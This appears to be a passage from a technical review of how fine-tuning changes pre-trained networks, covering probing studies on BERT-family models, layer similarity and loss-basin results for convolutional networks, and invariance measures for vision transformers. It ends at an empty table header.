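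These scores don't measure whether the changes matter for the task, so Merchant and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with its lower layers frozen. Accuracy on MNLI hardly fell unless they froze the last two layers as well. SQuAD needed about four unfrozen layers, and parsing needed more. In another test, they removed the top layers and fine-tuned the rest. Three layers were enough for nearly full accuracy on MNLI, and five were enough for SQuAD. Most MNLI examples therefore seem to need only shallow processing, so there is little need for fine-tuning to reorganise the rest of the network.

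Parsing required the deepest changes to BERT, even though probes can read a good deal of grammar from the pre-trained model. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a tree takes several layers, but they did not test this. Whatever the reason, a new task may need further training to use information that a probe can read.

The RSA scores also depended on the text. Fine-tuning changed the representations of MNLI or SQuAD inputs much more than those of Wikipedia sentences. The edge probes used sentences from other collections, such as news and web text, so they may have understated the loss on the task inputs that a fine-tuned model receives.

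### Longer training causes larger losses

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, found much larger losses. They fine-tuned BERT on five classification tasks, using either the full dataset or a sample of 7,000, 2,500 or 1,000 examples, for up to five passes over the data. They then trained linear probes on the resulting models. One probe, bigram shift, detects whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped. It scored 83.2% on pre-trained BERT's last layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. The table shows its accuracy after fine-tuning on four of the tasks.

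| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | 7,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? (364,000 pairs) | 54.1% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| MNLI (393,000 pairs) | 63.7% | 74.4% | 76.8% | 80.1% |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? (67,000 sentences) | 77.5% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? (8,500 sentences) | 89.5% | 89.3% | 88.8% | 88.1% |

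After full training on QQP, the last layer lost nearly 90% of its advantage over guessing. Layer 2 hardly changed in any of the models. CoLA was the only task that improved the score, presumably because spotting swapped words is a large part of judging grammar.

Larger datasets provide more varied examples but also more weight updates. Mehrafarin and colleagues separated these effects by giving every QQP model the same number of updates, equal to one pass over the full dataset. The probe scored 73.3% after fine-tuning on all the examples and 73.2% after fine-tuning repeatedly on 7,000 of them. On MNLI, the scores for small samples were also within two points of the score for the full dataset. The loss of pre-trained knowledge therefore depends mainly on how long fine-tuning continues, and little on the variety of the data.

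Fine-tuning BERT on less data also lowers its accuracy. After fine-tuning on 7,000 MNLI examples, it classified 74% of new pairs correctly, compared with 83% after fine-tuning on the full dataset.

Both teams fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, but Merchant and colleagues found drops of at most about 2 points, while Mehrafarin and colleagues found a drop of nearly 20 on bigram shift. Merchant and colleagues used edge probes, which are more powerful than linear probes and label words and phrases, while bigram shift requires a judgement about a whole sentence. Mehrafarin and colleagues may also have trained for longer, since the usual BERT recipe is three passes through the data. They found the same effect of dataset size with the structural probe, so sentence-level tests can't fully explain the gap.

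They also tested whether the changes could be reversed by fine-tuning the same model on several tasks in turn. When two tasks had datasets of similar size, such as CoLA and SST-2, the last task largely determined the probe scores. But fine-tuning on MRPC, a paraphrase task with 3,600 pairs, did not undo the effect of QQP. The reversals do not prove that the old information had remained in the model, because fine-tuning on CoLA could have taught the model word order again.

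### Other tasks and other models

BERT loses less linguistic knowledge in fine-tuning than some similar models do. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) used linear probes to test BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet for parts of speech, phrase boundaries and word meanings. RoBERTa is a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text, and XLNet learns to predict words in varying orders. BERT generally kept all of this knowledge up to layer 9, but when it was fine-tuned on MNLI, losses began between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, losses began at about layer 5, and probe accuracy at the top of the network fell by more than 35% and 70% respectively.

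Linguistic information survived in the higher layers after fine-tuning on textual entailment (RTE), paraphrase (MRPC) and sentence similarity (STS), but faded after fine-tuning on sentiment (SST-2), MNLI and question-answer matching (QNLI). Durrani and colleagues suggest that the tasks where it survived depend more on grammar. But those tasks also have fewer than 10,000 training examples each, while the others have at least 67,000. Given Mehrafarin and colleagues' results, dataset size is probably the better explanation.

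Even in RoBERTa and XLNet, the best layer lost less than 2% of its probe accuracy, so the networks as a whole still contained the information. They mostly lost redundancy. Durrani and colleagues ranked all the neurons in each network (the individual numbers in its representations) by how useful they were for predicting part of speech, then trained probes on only the most or least useful 5%. With the least useful 5%, accuracy for XLNet fell from 91.2% before fine-tuning to 10.3% after QNLI. RoBERTa's fell from 95.3% to 60.4% after SST-2, while BERT's fell only from 94.9% to 94.2%. With the most useful 5%, accuracy was at least 94.7% in every fine-tuned model.

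Probing results also depend on which part of the network the probe reads. BERT classifies a text using its first token, CLS, whose final state goes to the classification head. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, probed this token and, separately, the average of all the tokens. After BERT was fine-tuned on CoLA, the bigram-shift score in its upper layers rose by 4.7 points on the CLS token but only 1.5 on the average. Much of the apparent gain in grammar therefore came from gathering existing information into one token. In RoBERTa, they saw the CLS token spread its attention over more words in the last three layers.

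Fine-tuning on SST-2 lowered the same score in the upper layers of all three models tested: BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer. The CLS scores fell by 4.6, 7.2 and 5.2 points respectively. Averaging over all tokens made the drops smaller but did not remove them.

### Moved or erased

Mosbach and colleagues pointed out that a linear probe's accuracy can drop either because information is lost or because it is encoded differently. They also put the original word-prediction head back on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models and tested how well the models predicted hidden words. Predictions got worse as fine-tuning went on, and fine-tuning on SST-2 hurt them more than fine-tuning on CoLA. Replacing the last fine-tuned layers with pre-trained ones reversed most of the decline. But this experiment can't separate the two causes either, since the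 original head would do worse in either case.

In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) trained probes on pre-trained BERT to identify what kind of thing a word refers to in context. "Apple", for example, is an organisation in a sentence about shares and a food in a sentence about juice. They then fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and applied the old probes without retraining. At layer 11, the F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.835 to 0.072. New probes trained on the fine-tuned representations reached 0.735.

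The remaining drop of 0.1 from learning to label parts of speech is more than half of layer 11's advantage over a crude baseline. That baseline, which averages the starting vectors of all the words in the sentence and so ignores their order, scored about 0.16 below layer 11 of pre-trained BERT on a separate test set. Of the four tasks that Zhao and colleagues tried, part-of-speech labelling lowered the scores the most. Sentiment classification and named-entity recognition lowered them very little, and paraphrase detection slightly raised them.

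Fine-tuning BERT to label parts of speech damages its knowledge of word meanings because the task rewards the network for ignoring differences between words of the same type. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) showed this by probing BERT for the meanings of prepositions, such as whether "at" marks a place or a time, and measuring the gaps between the clusters for 40 meanings. Fine-tuning on parts of speech, which gives every preposition the same label, moved all 40 clusters closer to their nearest neighbours and lowered probe accuracy from 87.8% to 83.2%. Fine-tuning on a related preposition task widened most of the gaps and raised accuracy slightly, to 88.5%.

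Zhou and Srikumar also argue that the upper layers keep much of their original layout. They compared the distances between every pair of label clusters before and after fine-tuning and found a correlation above 0.5 even in the upper layers. That correlation is only moderate, and it covers only the labels of the task the network was learning. Fine-tuning trains the network to keep those labels apart, so the result provides little evidence about unrelated knowledge.

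*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) compares the features that sparse autoencoders find in BERT before and after fine-tuning, and concludes that the last layer "largely" discards general linguistic features. This suggests a greater loss than the probe results do, but the two findings are compatible if the lower layers keep the information and the last layer mostly drops it.

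### Readable but unused

The most serious objection to all these results is that a probe shows only what can be extracted from a representation, whether or not the model uses it. Merchant and colleagues raise this themselves, citing work by Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showing that fine-tuned language models rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. Such a model will tend to decide that "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer", because the first sentence contains every word of the second. Other researchers found that models can often predict the relation between two sentences from the wording of only one. Yet the structural probe can recover most of the parse tree from an MNLI model, and the edge probe for who did what to whom still scores 92.5.

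Merchant and colleagues conclude that the grammar is still available but may not affect the final answer. This would reconcile their results with those of Jiang and colleagues, whose measure counts a pattern only if it changes the output. Patterns that change the output matter more for a classifier's behaviour, but the information that remains readable may be just as important to someone who wants to fine-tune the model again on a different task.

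Probes can even find information that a task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran the experiments mentioned earlier, in which a linguistic property never varied, for *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They selected about 70,000 MNLI training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to choose an answer. They then trained a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, on these pairs. A probe recovered tense from the network's representations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing.

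Most of this information came from pre-training, in the form of word vectors learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on ordinary MNLI pairs, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So networks can keep pre-trained information that their new task does not require. This supports Merchant and colleagues' claim that such information survives, but it also means that high probe accuracy after fine-tuning is not evidence that the network uses the information. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, but there is no obvious reason to expect transformers to behave differently.

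A powerful probe can recover information that fine-tuning has made harder to read, and so hide part of the loss in before-and-after comparisons. Merchant and colleagues used a network with random weights to control for what a probe can learn by itself, and Durrani and colleagues used arbitrary labels, but neither control addresses this problem. Studies that used small neural networks as probes tended to report better survival than those that used linear probes. The type of probe is probably only one cause, because the studies also differed in tasks and training, and Merchant and colleagues found only small losses with their structural probe, which is linear.

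Grammar can also become harder to read from a model's representations without harming its performance on the task. In *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT, to classify the sentiment of reviews. The ordinary model classified 90.6% of the English test reviews correctly, and a linear probe could identify the grammatical relations of 46.2% of the words. Another version received the correct relations during training, at the step that combines the word representations. The probe's accuracy fell to 29.8%, apparently because the network no longer had to work out the relations itself, but sentiment accuracy was 91.4%.

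A third version had an extra training objective that grouped words by grammatical relation. The probe then scored 90.4% and sentiment accuracy rose to 93.1%, so grammar may help a little. But the accuracy gain is only about ten reviews out of 407, from a single training run.

The 46.2% does not measure how much grammar survived fine-tuning, because Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez did not probe the model before fine-tuning. The probe also recognised only 8% of negations, even though the word "not" marks most of them. This suggests that the probe itself had too little training.

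Showing that a model uses grammar requires an intervention, such as removing the grammatical information from a representation and checking whether the answers change. Durrani and colleagues ran a similar but less targeted test by deleting layers. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without its top six layers, and to 61.6% without its bottom six. They attribute the difference to the linguistic knowledge in the lower layers. However, the upper layers depend on the lower ones for more than grammar, so deleting the lower layers would probably reduce accuracy whether or not the network used grammar.

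The evidence that BERT uses grammar is slightly better for its original task, predicting hidden words. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that how well BERT matched verbs to singular or plural subjects depended on how early or late in its layers it assembled the sentence's overall structure. Predicting a hidden verb requires this kind of agreement, which is mostly unnecessary for classifying reviews as positive or negative.

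### Newer encoders

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2018 and 2019, and nobody seems to have repeated Merchant and colleagues' tests on a newer general-purpose text encoder. Researchers probe newer encoders for grammar. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) covers ModernBERT and DeBERTa-v3 alongside BERT, but it compares different architectures rather than the same model before and after fine-tuning.

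The closest recent equivalent is in chemistry. In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) studied eight encoders pre-trained on molecules written as strings of characters, much as BERT is pre-trained on sentences. They tested whether linear probes could detect molecular structures such as rings or acid groups, before and after fine-tuning the models to predict how well a molecule dissolves in water or in fat.

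Fine-tuning changed the probe scores much less than pre-training had, and mostly in the upper layers. For the fat task, scores changed more for the structures that chemists consider important than for the others, and probes for acid groups usually improved. In networks that started from random weights, however, fine-tuning mostly made the structures harder for probes to detect in the upper layers.

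These results agree with Merchant and colleagues', but the datasets are small, with 4,200 molecules for one task and 1,127 for the other. Mehrafarin and colleagues also found little damage after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, so the chemistry models may look robust only because their training was short. Both tasks also involve predicting a number rather than a class.

The details of the BERT results may not carry over to the newer text encoders. ModernBERT has 22 layers where BERT has 12, and it handles word order inside the attention step instead of adding position information to the input. RoBERTa has as many layers as BERT and nearly the same design, yet its losses began about four layers earlier, so it would be unwise to assume ModernBERT's begin at any particular depth.

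## Convolutional networks: which pre-trained layers are kept and which are overwritten

Fine-tuning a convolutional network, like fine-tuning BERT, usually changes the layers near the input least and the layers near the output most. Networks also keep more of what they learned when the new images and labels resemble those used in pre-training. But the new task does not necessarily rely on a layer that has barely changed. In large networks, early layers change little even when they start from random weights, and part of the benefit of pre-training remains after researchers destroy every pre-trained feature. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and newer work has checked only parts of them on convolutional networks.

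### Visual features or pixel statistics

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on four downstream tasks, with 50,000 training images for each. Three came from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. The fourth was detecting five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from CheXpert. The researchers also trained the same architecture on each task from random weights.

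Pre-training helped on all four tasks, and most on photographs. On clip art, the fine-tuned network classified 74.3% of test images correctly, compared with 57.9% for the network trained from scratch. Pre-training may help because the network reuses its detectors for edges, textures and object parts, but this explanation fits X-rays and line drawings less well, because they look very different from ImageNet photographs.

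To separate feature reuse from other benefits of pre-training, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the downstream images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks leave parts such as an ear or a wheel intact, but as the blocks shrink, shuffling breaks up shapes and then textures. With single-pixel blocks, only the mixture of colours remains. In the most extreme version, they moved each pixel's red, green and blue values separately.

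As the blocks shrank, accuracy fell for both pre-trained networks and networks that started from random weights. The relative advantage of pre-training also shrank on photographs and clip art, as expected if it came from visual features, but it did not shrink on line drawings. Pre-trained networks learned at about the same speed however small the blocks were, while the others slowed down drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pre-training also transfers "low-level statistics", meaning information about the distribution of pixel values.

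The test is good evidence that pre-training has a benefit that doesn't depend on visual features, but weaker evidence about what that benefit is. The pre-trained weights may simply have been a suitable size, which would speed up training on any input, shuffled or not. The networks also had no batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training, so the size of the starting weights may have mattered more than usual.

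### Keeping the scale and discarding the features

An earlier paper, *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), had already tested the effect of weight size. It trained several convolutional networks on CheXpert and on about 250,000 photographs of the retina, where the task was to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. With all the retina images, pre-training on ImageNet raised ResNet-50's AUC only from 96.4% to 96.7%. With 5,000 images, it raised the AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%.

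They then replaced each layer's pre-trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. This preserves the scale of the weights but destroys all the features. The table shows ResNet-50's AUC on retina images after training from three starting points.

| Training images | Ordinary random weights | Random weights with pre-trained scale | Pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
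| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, the right scale alone produced 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pre-training added. With more images, the differences are too small to split this way. The right scale also sped up training.

The rest of the speed-up came mostly from the lowest layers. Raghu and colleagues copied pre-trained weights into the first few layers of a ResNet-50 and started the others from random weights. Copying the first convolution alone gave a larger gain in speed than adding any later block of layers. Striped edge detectors generated by a formula worked as well in the first layer as the filters learned from ImageNet. When they copied the weights up to the second of the network's four blocks and halved the width of the remaining layers, the network matched full transfer in both speed and AUC.

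Early layers mattered less for accuracy when data was scarce. With 5,000 retina images, copying only the first convolution raised the AUC by 0.7 points, compared with 2.4 for copying everything.

These results don't generalise to every medical task. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) covered datasets that varied more in size and in their distance from ImageNet. It found that where transfer worked well, weight statistics could not explain most of the gain, which correlated strongly with evidence of feature reuse. The two studies are compatible, since weight scale can explain much of a small gain and still leave most of a large one unexplained.

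### Similarity from layer to layer

Neyshabur and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers of each fine-tuned ResNet-50 with those of the pre-trained network, and to compare two networks fine-tuned from the same weights.

| Part of the network | X-rays: fine-tuned vs pre-trained | X-rays: two fine-tuned networks | Clip art: fine-tuned vs pre-trained | Clip art: two fine-tuned networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
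| First convolution | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Block 1 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Block 2 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Block 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Block 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

When a network is fine-tuned on X-rays, its similarity to the pre-trained network falls steadily with depth to almost none, but with clip art the last block is the most similar. This is plausible because clip art shows everyday objects, so detectors for whole objects remain useful, while X-rays contain nothing for them to detect.

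The order of these numbers is more reliable than their size. No comparison involving a network trained from scratch exceeded 0.09, yet two networks trained from scratch reached 0.80 in Yong and colleagues' experiments. Two networks fine-tuned on clip art each had a CKA of 0.50 with the same original but only 0.12 with each other, which is also odd. The early layers resemble the originals less after fine-tuning on clip art than on X-rays, although clip art is more similar to ImageNet.

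Other measures support the general pattern. In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas avoided CKA because later research had questioned its reliability. They used two distances instead. One is the gap that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. In VGG19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, early layers consistently stayed closer to the pre-trained network than deeper layers did. The distance grew during fine-tuning in nearly every layer.

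Raghu and colleagues compared pairs of networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of neurons in one network that rise and fall with combinations in the other. Two ResNet-50s fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights scored 0.87 for similarity at the first convolution, while two trained from scratch scored 0.65. In the last block, the scores were 0.31 and 0.28, so this method detected almost no effect of pre-training there.

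An early layer that barely changes during fine-tuning doesn't necessarily hold useful pre-trained filters. "Transfusion: Understanding Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging" reports that large networks changed much less during training than small ones, especially near the input, even when they started from random weights. ResNet-50 has far more weights than a five-class medical task needs, so its first layer can stay nearly the same whether or not its filters are useful. A network with about a tenth as many weights changed more, and fine-tuning erased some of its pre-trained edge detectors. When trained from scratch on retina images, the smaller network didn't seem to learn edge detectors at all.

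### Resetting one layer at a time

Resetting a layer tests whether its changes matter. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) describes returning one layer of a ResNet-18 to its weights from earlier in training, leaving the other layers at their final values, and measuring the loss of accuracy. Many layers can be reset with little effect on accuracy, but a few cannot, and researchers call these critical.

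If resetting a layer of a fine-tuned network to its pre-trained weights doesn't hurt performance, that layer didn't need fine-tuning. When Neyshabur and colleagues ran this test on X-rays, the first convolution and the final classification layer were both critical. That is unsurprising for the final layer, which starts from random weights. But the first convolution was critical even though it had changed least by CKA, so a small change in one layer can evidently matter a great deal to the layers that follow.

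They also used a more gradual version of the test, which moves a layer part of the way back and adds random noise:

$$\mu_{i}=\min_{0\le\alpha,\sigma\le 1}\left\{\frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta_i^{F}-\theta_i^{0}\rVert_F^2}{\sigma^2}\;:\;\text{average loss with layer } i \text{ at } (1-\alpha)\theta_i^{0}+\alpha\theta_i^{F}+\text{noise}\le\epsilon\right\}$$

Here θ⁰ is the layer's starting weights, θᶠ is its final weights, α is how far the weights are along the line from θ⁰ to θᶠ, σ is the size of the noise, and ε is the largest loss allowed. The score is low if the layer works with weights close to θ⁰ and tolerates a lot of noise. Layers closer to the output had higher scores, and Neyshabur and colleagues take this as confirmation that early layers are general and later ones specialised.

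Resetting a layer may reduce accuracy partly because its neighbours have adapted to its newer weights. Yosinski and colleagues found that adjacent layers adapt to each other during training, so separating them can reduce accuracy even if the features are general.

Recent work also casts some doubt on whether late filters are specialised. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on the "master key filters" hypothesis of Zahra Babaiee and colleagues, which holds that even deep filters are general. The hypothesis concerns depthwise-separable networks, in which each filter processes one channel and separate weights combine the channels. If the hypothesis is right, much of a late layer's specialisation must be in how it combines filter outputs, so fine-tuning could change the layer's representation a lot without new filters.

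### One low-loss region

Two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point remain compatible in an unusual way: a researcher can average their weights and get a network that still works. If A and B are the two networks, every mixture of them has weights

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_A+\lambda\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

When two networks, A and B, are trained separately from scratch, mixtures of their weights near the midpoint usually perform badly. One reason is that the same position may hold an edge detector in A and a colour detector in B, and the average of the two detects neither edges nor colours. When accuracy stays high all the way from A to B, researchers say the networks are in the same low-loss region, or basin.

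Neyshabur and colleagues mixed the weights of pairs of networks and found no drop in performance when both had been fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights. Some mixtures slightly outperformed both originals. Performance dropped clearly when both networks had been trained from scratch, even if they began with identical random weights. The fine-tuned networks were also closer in weight space. Two fine-tuned on clip art ended up 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch, although the difference was much smaller for X-rays, at 200 and 255. Networks fine-tuned on different DomainNet collections were also compatible, and mixing one trained on photographs with one trained on clip art improved accuracy.

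So fine-tuning seems to leave the broad arrangement of the network in place. But the low loss is on the downstream task, so it doesn't measure how much of the old ability survives. Finding out whether a fine-tuned ResNet-50 still recognises ImageNet classes requires a separate test.

There is weaker evidence that networks starting from the same pre-trained weights make similar mistakes. A pair of networks fine-tuned on clip art had fewer images that only one of them got wrong than a pair trained from scratch, but it also made fewer mistakes overall. Of the images that at least one network in a pair got wrong, the share that both got wrong was 72% for the fine-tuned pair and 77% for the pair trained from scratch.

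Staying in the region seems to matter for accuracy. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, confirmed that ResNet-50s fine-tuned on three image datasets stay in a shared region. They then pushed the networks further away with repeated cycles of training at a raised learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. With each cycle, training accuracy held steady or rose while test accuracy fell, most sharply in networks that left the region. The networks were fitting the new training images more closely and losing the advantage of pre-training. The paper doesn't settle whether a better method could move networks out of the region without this loss.

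Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) qualify this result in *The Butterfly Effect*, the most thorough recent test. They pre-trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned each on the other dataset. They made two copies of a network, slightly altered the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Copies of a fully pre-trained network tended to stay in the same region, but those taken 0.24% of the way through pre-training drifted apart much more, almost as much as networks trained from scratch. Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse. For BERT, more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, so the result for convolutional networks may not hold for language models.

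According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the two usual conditions for connecting networks in a straight line are still shared early training and reordering one network's neurons to match the other's.

### Unlearning what the new task can't use

Networks can also lose pre-trained structure in their early layers. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, pre-trained a small network with four convolutional blocks on CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 5,000 new images whose labels were correct, partly or completely random, or all shifted by the same amount. Shifting the labels preserves the groups but changes their names, so all cats might become "deer". The researchers also fine-tuned the network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

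With correct labels, the early layers hardly changed, as measured by CKA. Shifted labels and house numbers changed them more, but much less than random labels did. The more random the labels were, the more the layers changed. After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the network's representations were more similar to those it had with its original random weights than to those it had after pre-training. Goerttler and Obermayer describe this as unlearning.

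In networks trained from scratch, the effect was reversed, and random labels changed the early layers less than correct labels did. So random labels don't always require large changes. The large changes in pre-trained networks probably occur because pre-training places images of cats near one another, which makes it harder to memorise a different arbitrary label for each cat.

This is good evidence that the labels can cause unlearning even when the images are of the same kind. However, the network was tiny, nobody fine-tunes on random labels in practice, and Goerttler and Obermayer did not use probes to check whether the old information was gone or only rearranged.

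Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues instead varied the images, fine-tuning ImageNet networks on animal photographs (AwA2), scenes such as bedrooms and mountains (15-Scene), and fruit against a plain white background (Fruits). The table gives the average distance from the pre-trained network, where 0 means no change.

| Network | Animals | Scenes | Fruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
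| DenseNet-121 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

They attribute the large drift on Fruits to the unfamiliar white background, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher for Fruits than for the other datasets. A higher learning rate would increase drift on any images, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

Their pictures of individual filters show what the drift looks like. For each image in a class, they found where a filter responded most strongly, cut out that part and averaged the cut-outs. Deep filters in the animal networks kept responding to much the same patterns. In the Fruits networks, filters that had responded to the fruit itself also began responding to the change in colour between the fruit and the white background. One filter in the middle of ResNet-50 shifted from the object towards the background, while two early filters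 in VGG19 fine-tuned on scenes highlighted the same parts of a forest photograph throughout. These are a few chosen examples, so we can't tell from them how many filters changed their role.

A controlled experiment in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) gives cleaner evidence that the relation between the tasks matters. Researchers varied how strongly two tasks were correlated, trained a network on one, and then retrained some of its layers for the other. Retraining more layers improved accuracy, but by less when the tasks were more correlated, which suggests that the deeper pre-trained layers were already useful. The result held for fully connected and convolutional networks. Neyshabur and colleagues had found something similar with ImageNet networks saved at different stages of pre-training. The accuracy gain stopped growing after about 10 passes through ImageNet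 for line drawings, but kept growing until about the 60th for photographs and clip art.

Recent medical studies agree, although they used transformers. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) reports that networks for outlining organs and tumours reused their low and middle layers on CT scans but changed at every layer on MR images. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* that a vision transformer lost far more of its ability to classify ImageNet photographs after fine-tuning on chest X-rays than after fine-tuning on four other medical datasets.

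Networks that keep less of their pre-training can perform better on the new task. In *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026), the best-performing versions of two networks were those whose deeper layers had changed most from pre-training.

Distance between datasets may not be the whole explanation either. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) compared weight matrices before and after fine-tuning to see whether the directions each matrix amplifies most stayed the same. Models made for satellite and other Earth-observation images changed far more than natural-image models such as CLIP and DINO, and kept much less of their pre-trained structure. These models are usually pre-trained on Earth-observation images too, so their pre-training data should match the new task more closely than ImageNet matches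 X-rays. Some pre-trained weights may be easy to overwrite because pre-training didn't make them very useful.

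## Vision transformers: which learned invariances survive, layer by layer

A network that gives a photograph and a slightly darker copy the same representation has learned an invariance to lighting. Fine-tuning can undo this kind of pre-trained knowledge. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, measured how well invariances survive in each layer. They concluded that the reusable invariances are mostly in shallow layers (those near the input), and that fine-tuning moves the invariances of deep layers towards shallower ones. The first conclusion is roughly right, although the very first layers change more than the ones just after them. The second is doubtful, because the same measurements could arise even if no invariances had moved.

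### Images that a layer represents identically

We can define a layer's invariances by listing, for any image, all the other images that the layer represents in the same way. Every later layer works from that representation, so none can recover the differences. These sets of images can therefore grow with depth but never shrink, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Early layers usually discard little, so the images in their sets look much alike.

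Invariances help only if they suit the task. Ignoring plumage colour helps a model tell birds from aeroplanes but makes it harder to tell bird species apart. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) tested this with synthetic images and found that the right invariances improved performance on a new task, while invariance to features the task needed harmed it.

### Measuring shared invariances

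Merlin and colleagues used a score called STIR (similarity through inverted representations), from Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. To find how far network B shares the invariances of network A:

1. Take a set of ordinary images, *X*.
2. For each one, start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient descent until a chosen layer of A represents the result almost exactly as it represents the original. Call these matched images *X′*.
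3. Run both sets through B.
4. Use CKA to compare B's representations of *X* with B's representations of *X′*.

Averaging over *k* sets of matched images gives

$$\mathrm{STIR}(B\mid A)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'}\mathrm{CKA}\big(B(X),\,B(X')\big)$$

A score near 1 means that B also ignores the differences that A ignores.

STIR depends on the order of the networks. Suppose A represents only shape, while B represents shape and colour. Images that A represents identically can have any colour, so B represents them differently and STIR(B | A) is low. Images that B represents identically have the same shape and colour, so A also represents them identically and STIR(A | B) is 1. Ordinary CKA between A and B is the same in either order.

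Merlin and colleagues used the two directions to define two measures for each layer:

$$\text{forgetting}=1-\mathrm{STIR}(\text{fine-tuned}\mid\text{pre-trained}),\qquad \text{learning}=1-\mathrm{STIR}(\text{pre-trained}\mid\text{fine-tuned})$$

The terms "learning" and "forgetting" can mislead when applied to invariances. When a layer learns an invariance, its output stops reflecting a difference between inputs, so learning is closer to losing information than forgetting is. Forgetting an invariance means that the output starts to reflect a difference it previously did not.

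A network can lose one of its two coordinates and still have a perfect forgetting score of 0. In the earlier example with four inputs at (±1, ±1), this happens if fine-tuning erases the second coordinate. The pre-trained layer gave every input its own representation, so it had no invariances to forget. The fine-tuned layer can't distinguish (1, 1) from (1, −1). If the inputs that match the originals in the fine-tuned layer have unrelated second coordinates, STIR is 16/32 and learning is 0.5.

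In practice the two measures nearly always rose and fell together. Their correlation was 0.97 for networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images.

### Networks and baselines

Merlin and colleagues used 12-layer vision transformers that cut each 224-pixel-wide image into 32-pixel patches. They fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford-IIIT Pet (photographs of cats and dogs) and EuroSAT (satellite images). For each dataset, they trained one copy to classify the images and another to reconstruct them from their representations. For the two CIFAR datasets, they also tested networks pre-trained on the other CIFAR dataset and networks trained from random weights. They computed each STIR score from 500 images, with 50 adjustment steps per image, and averaged three repetitions.

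| Starting weights | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
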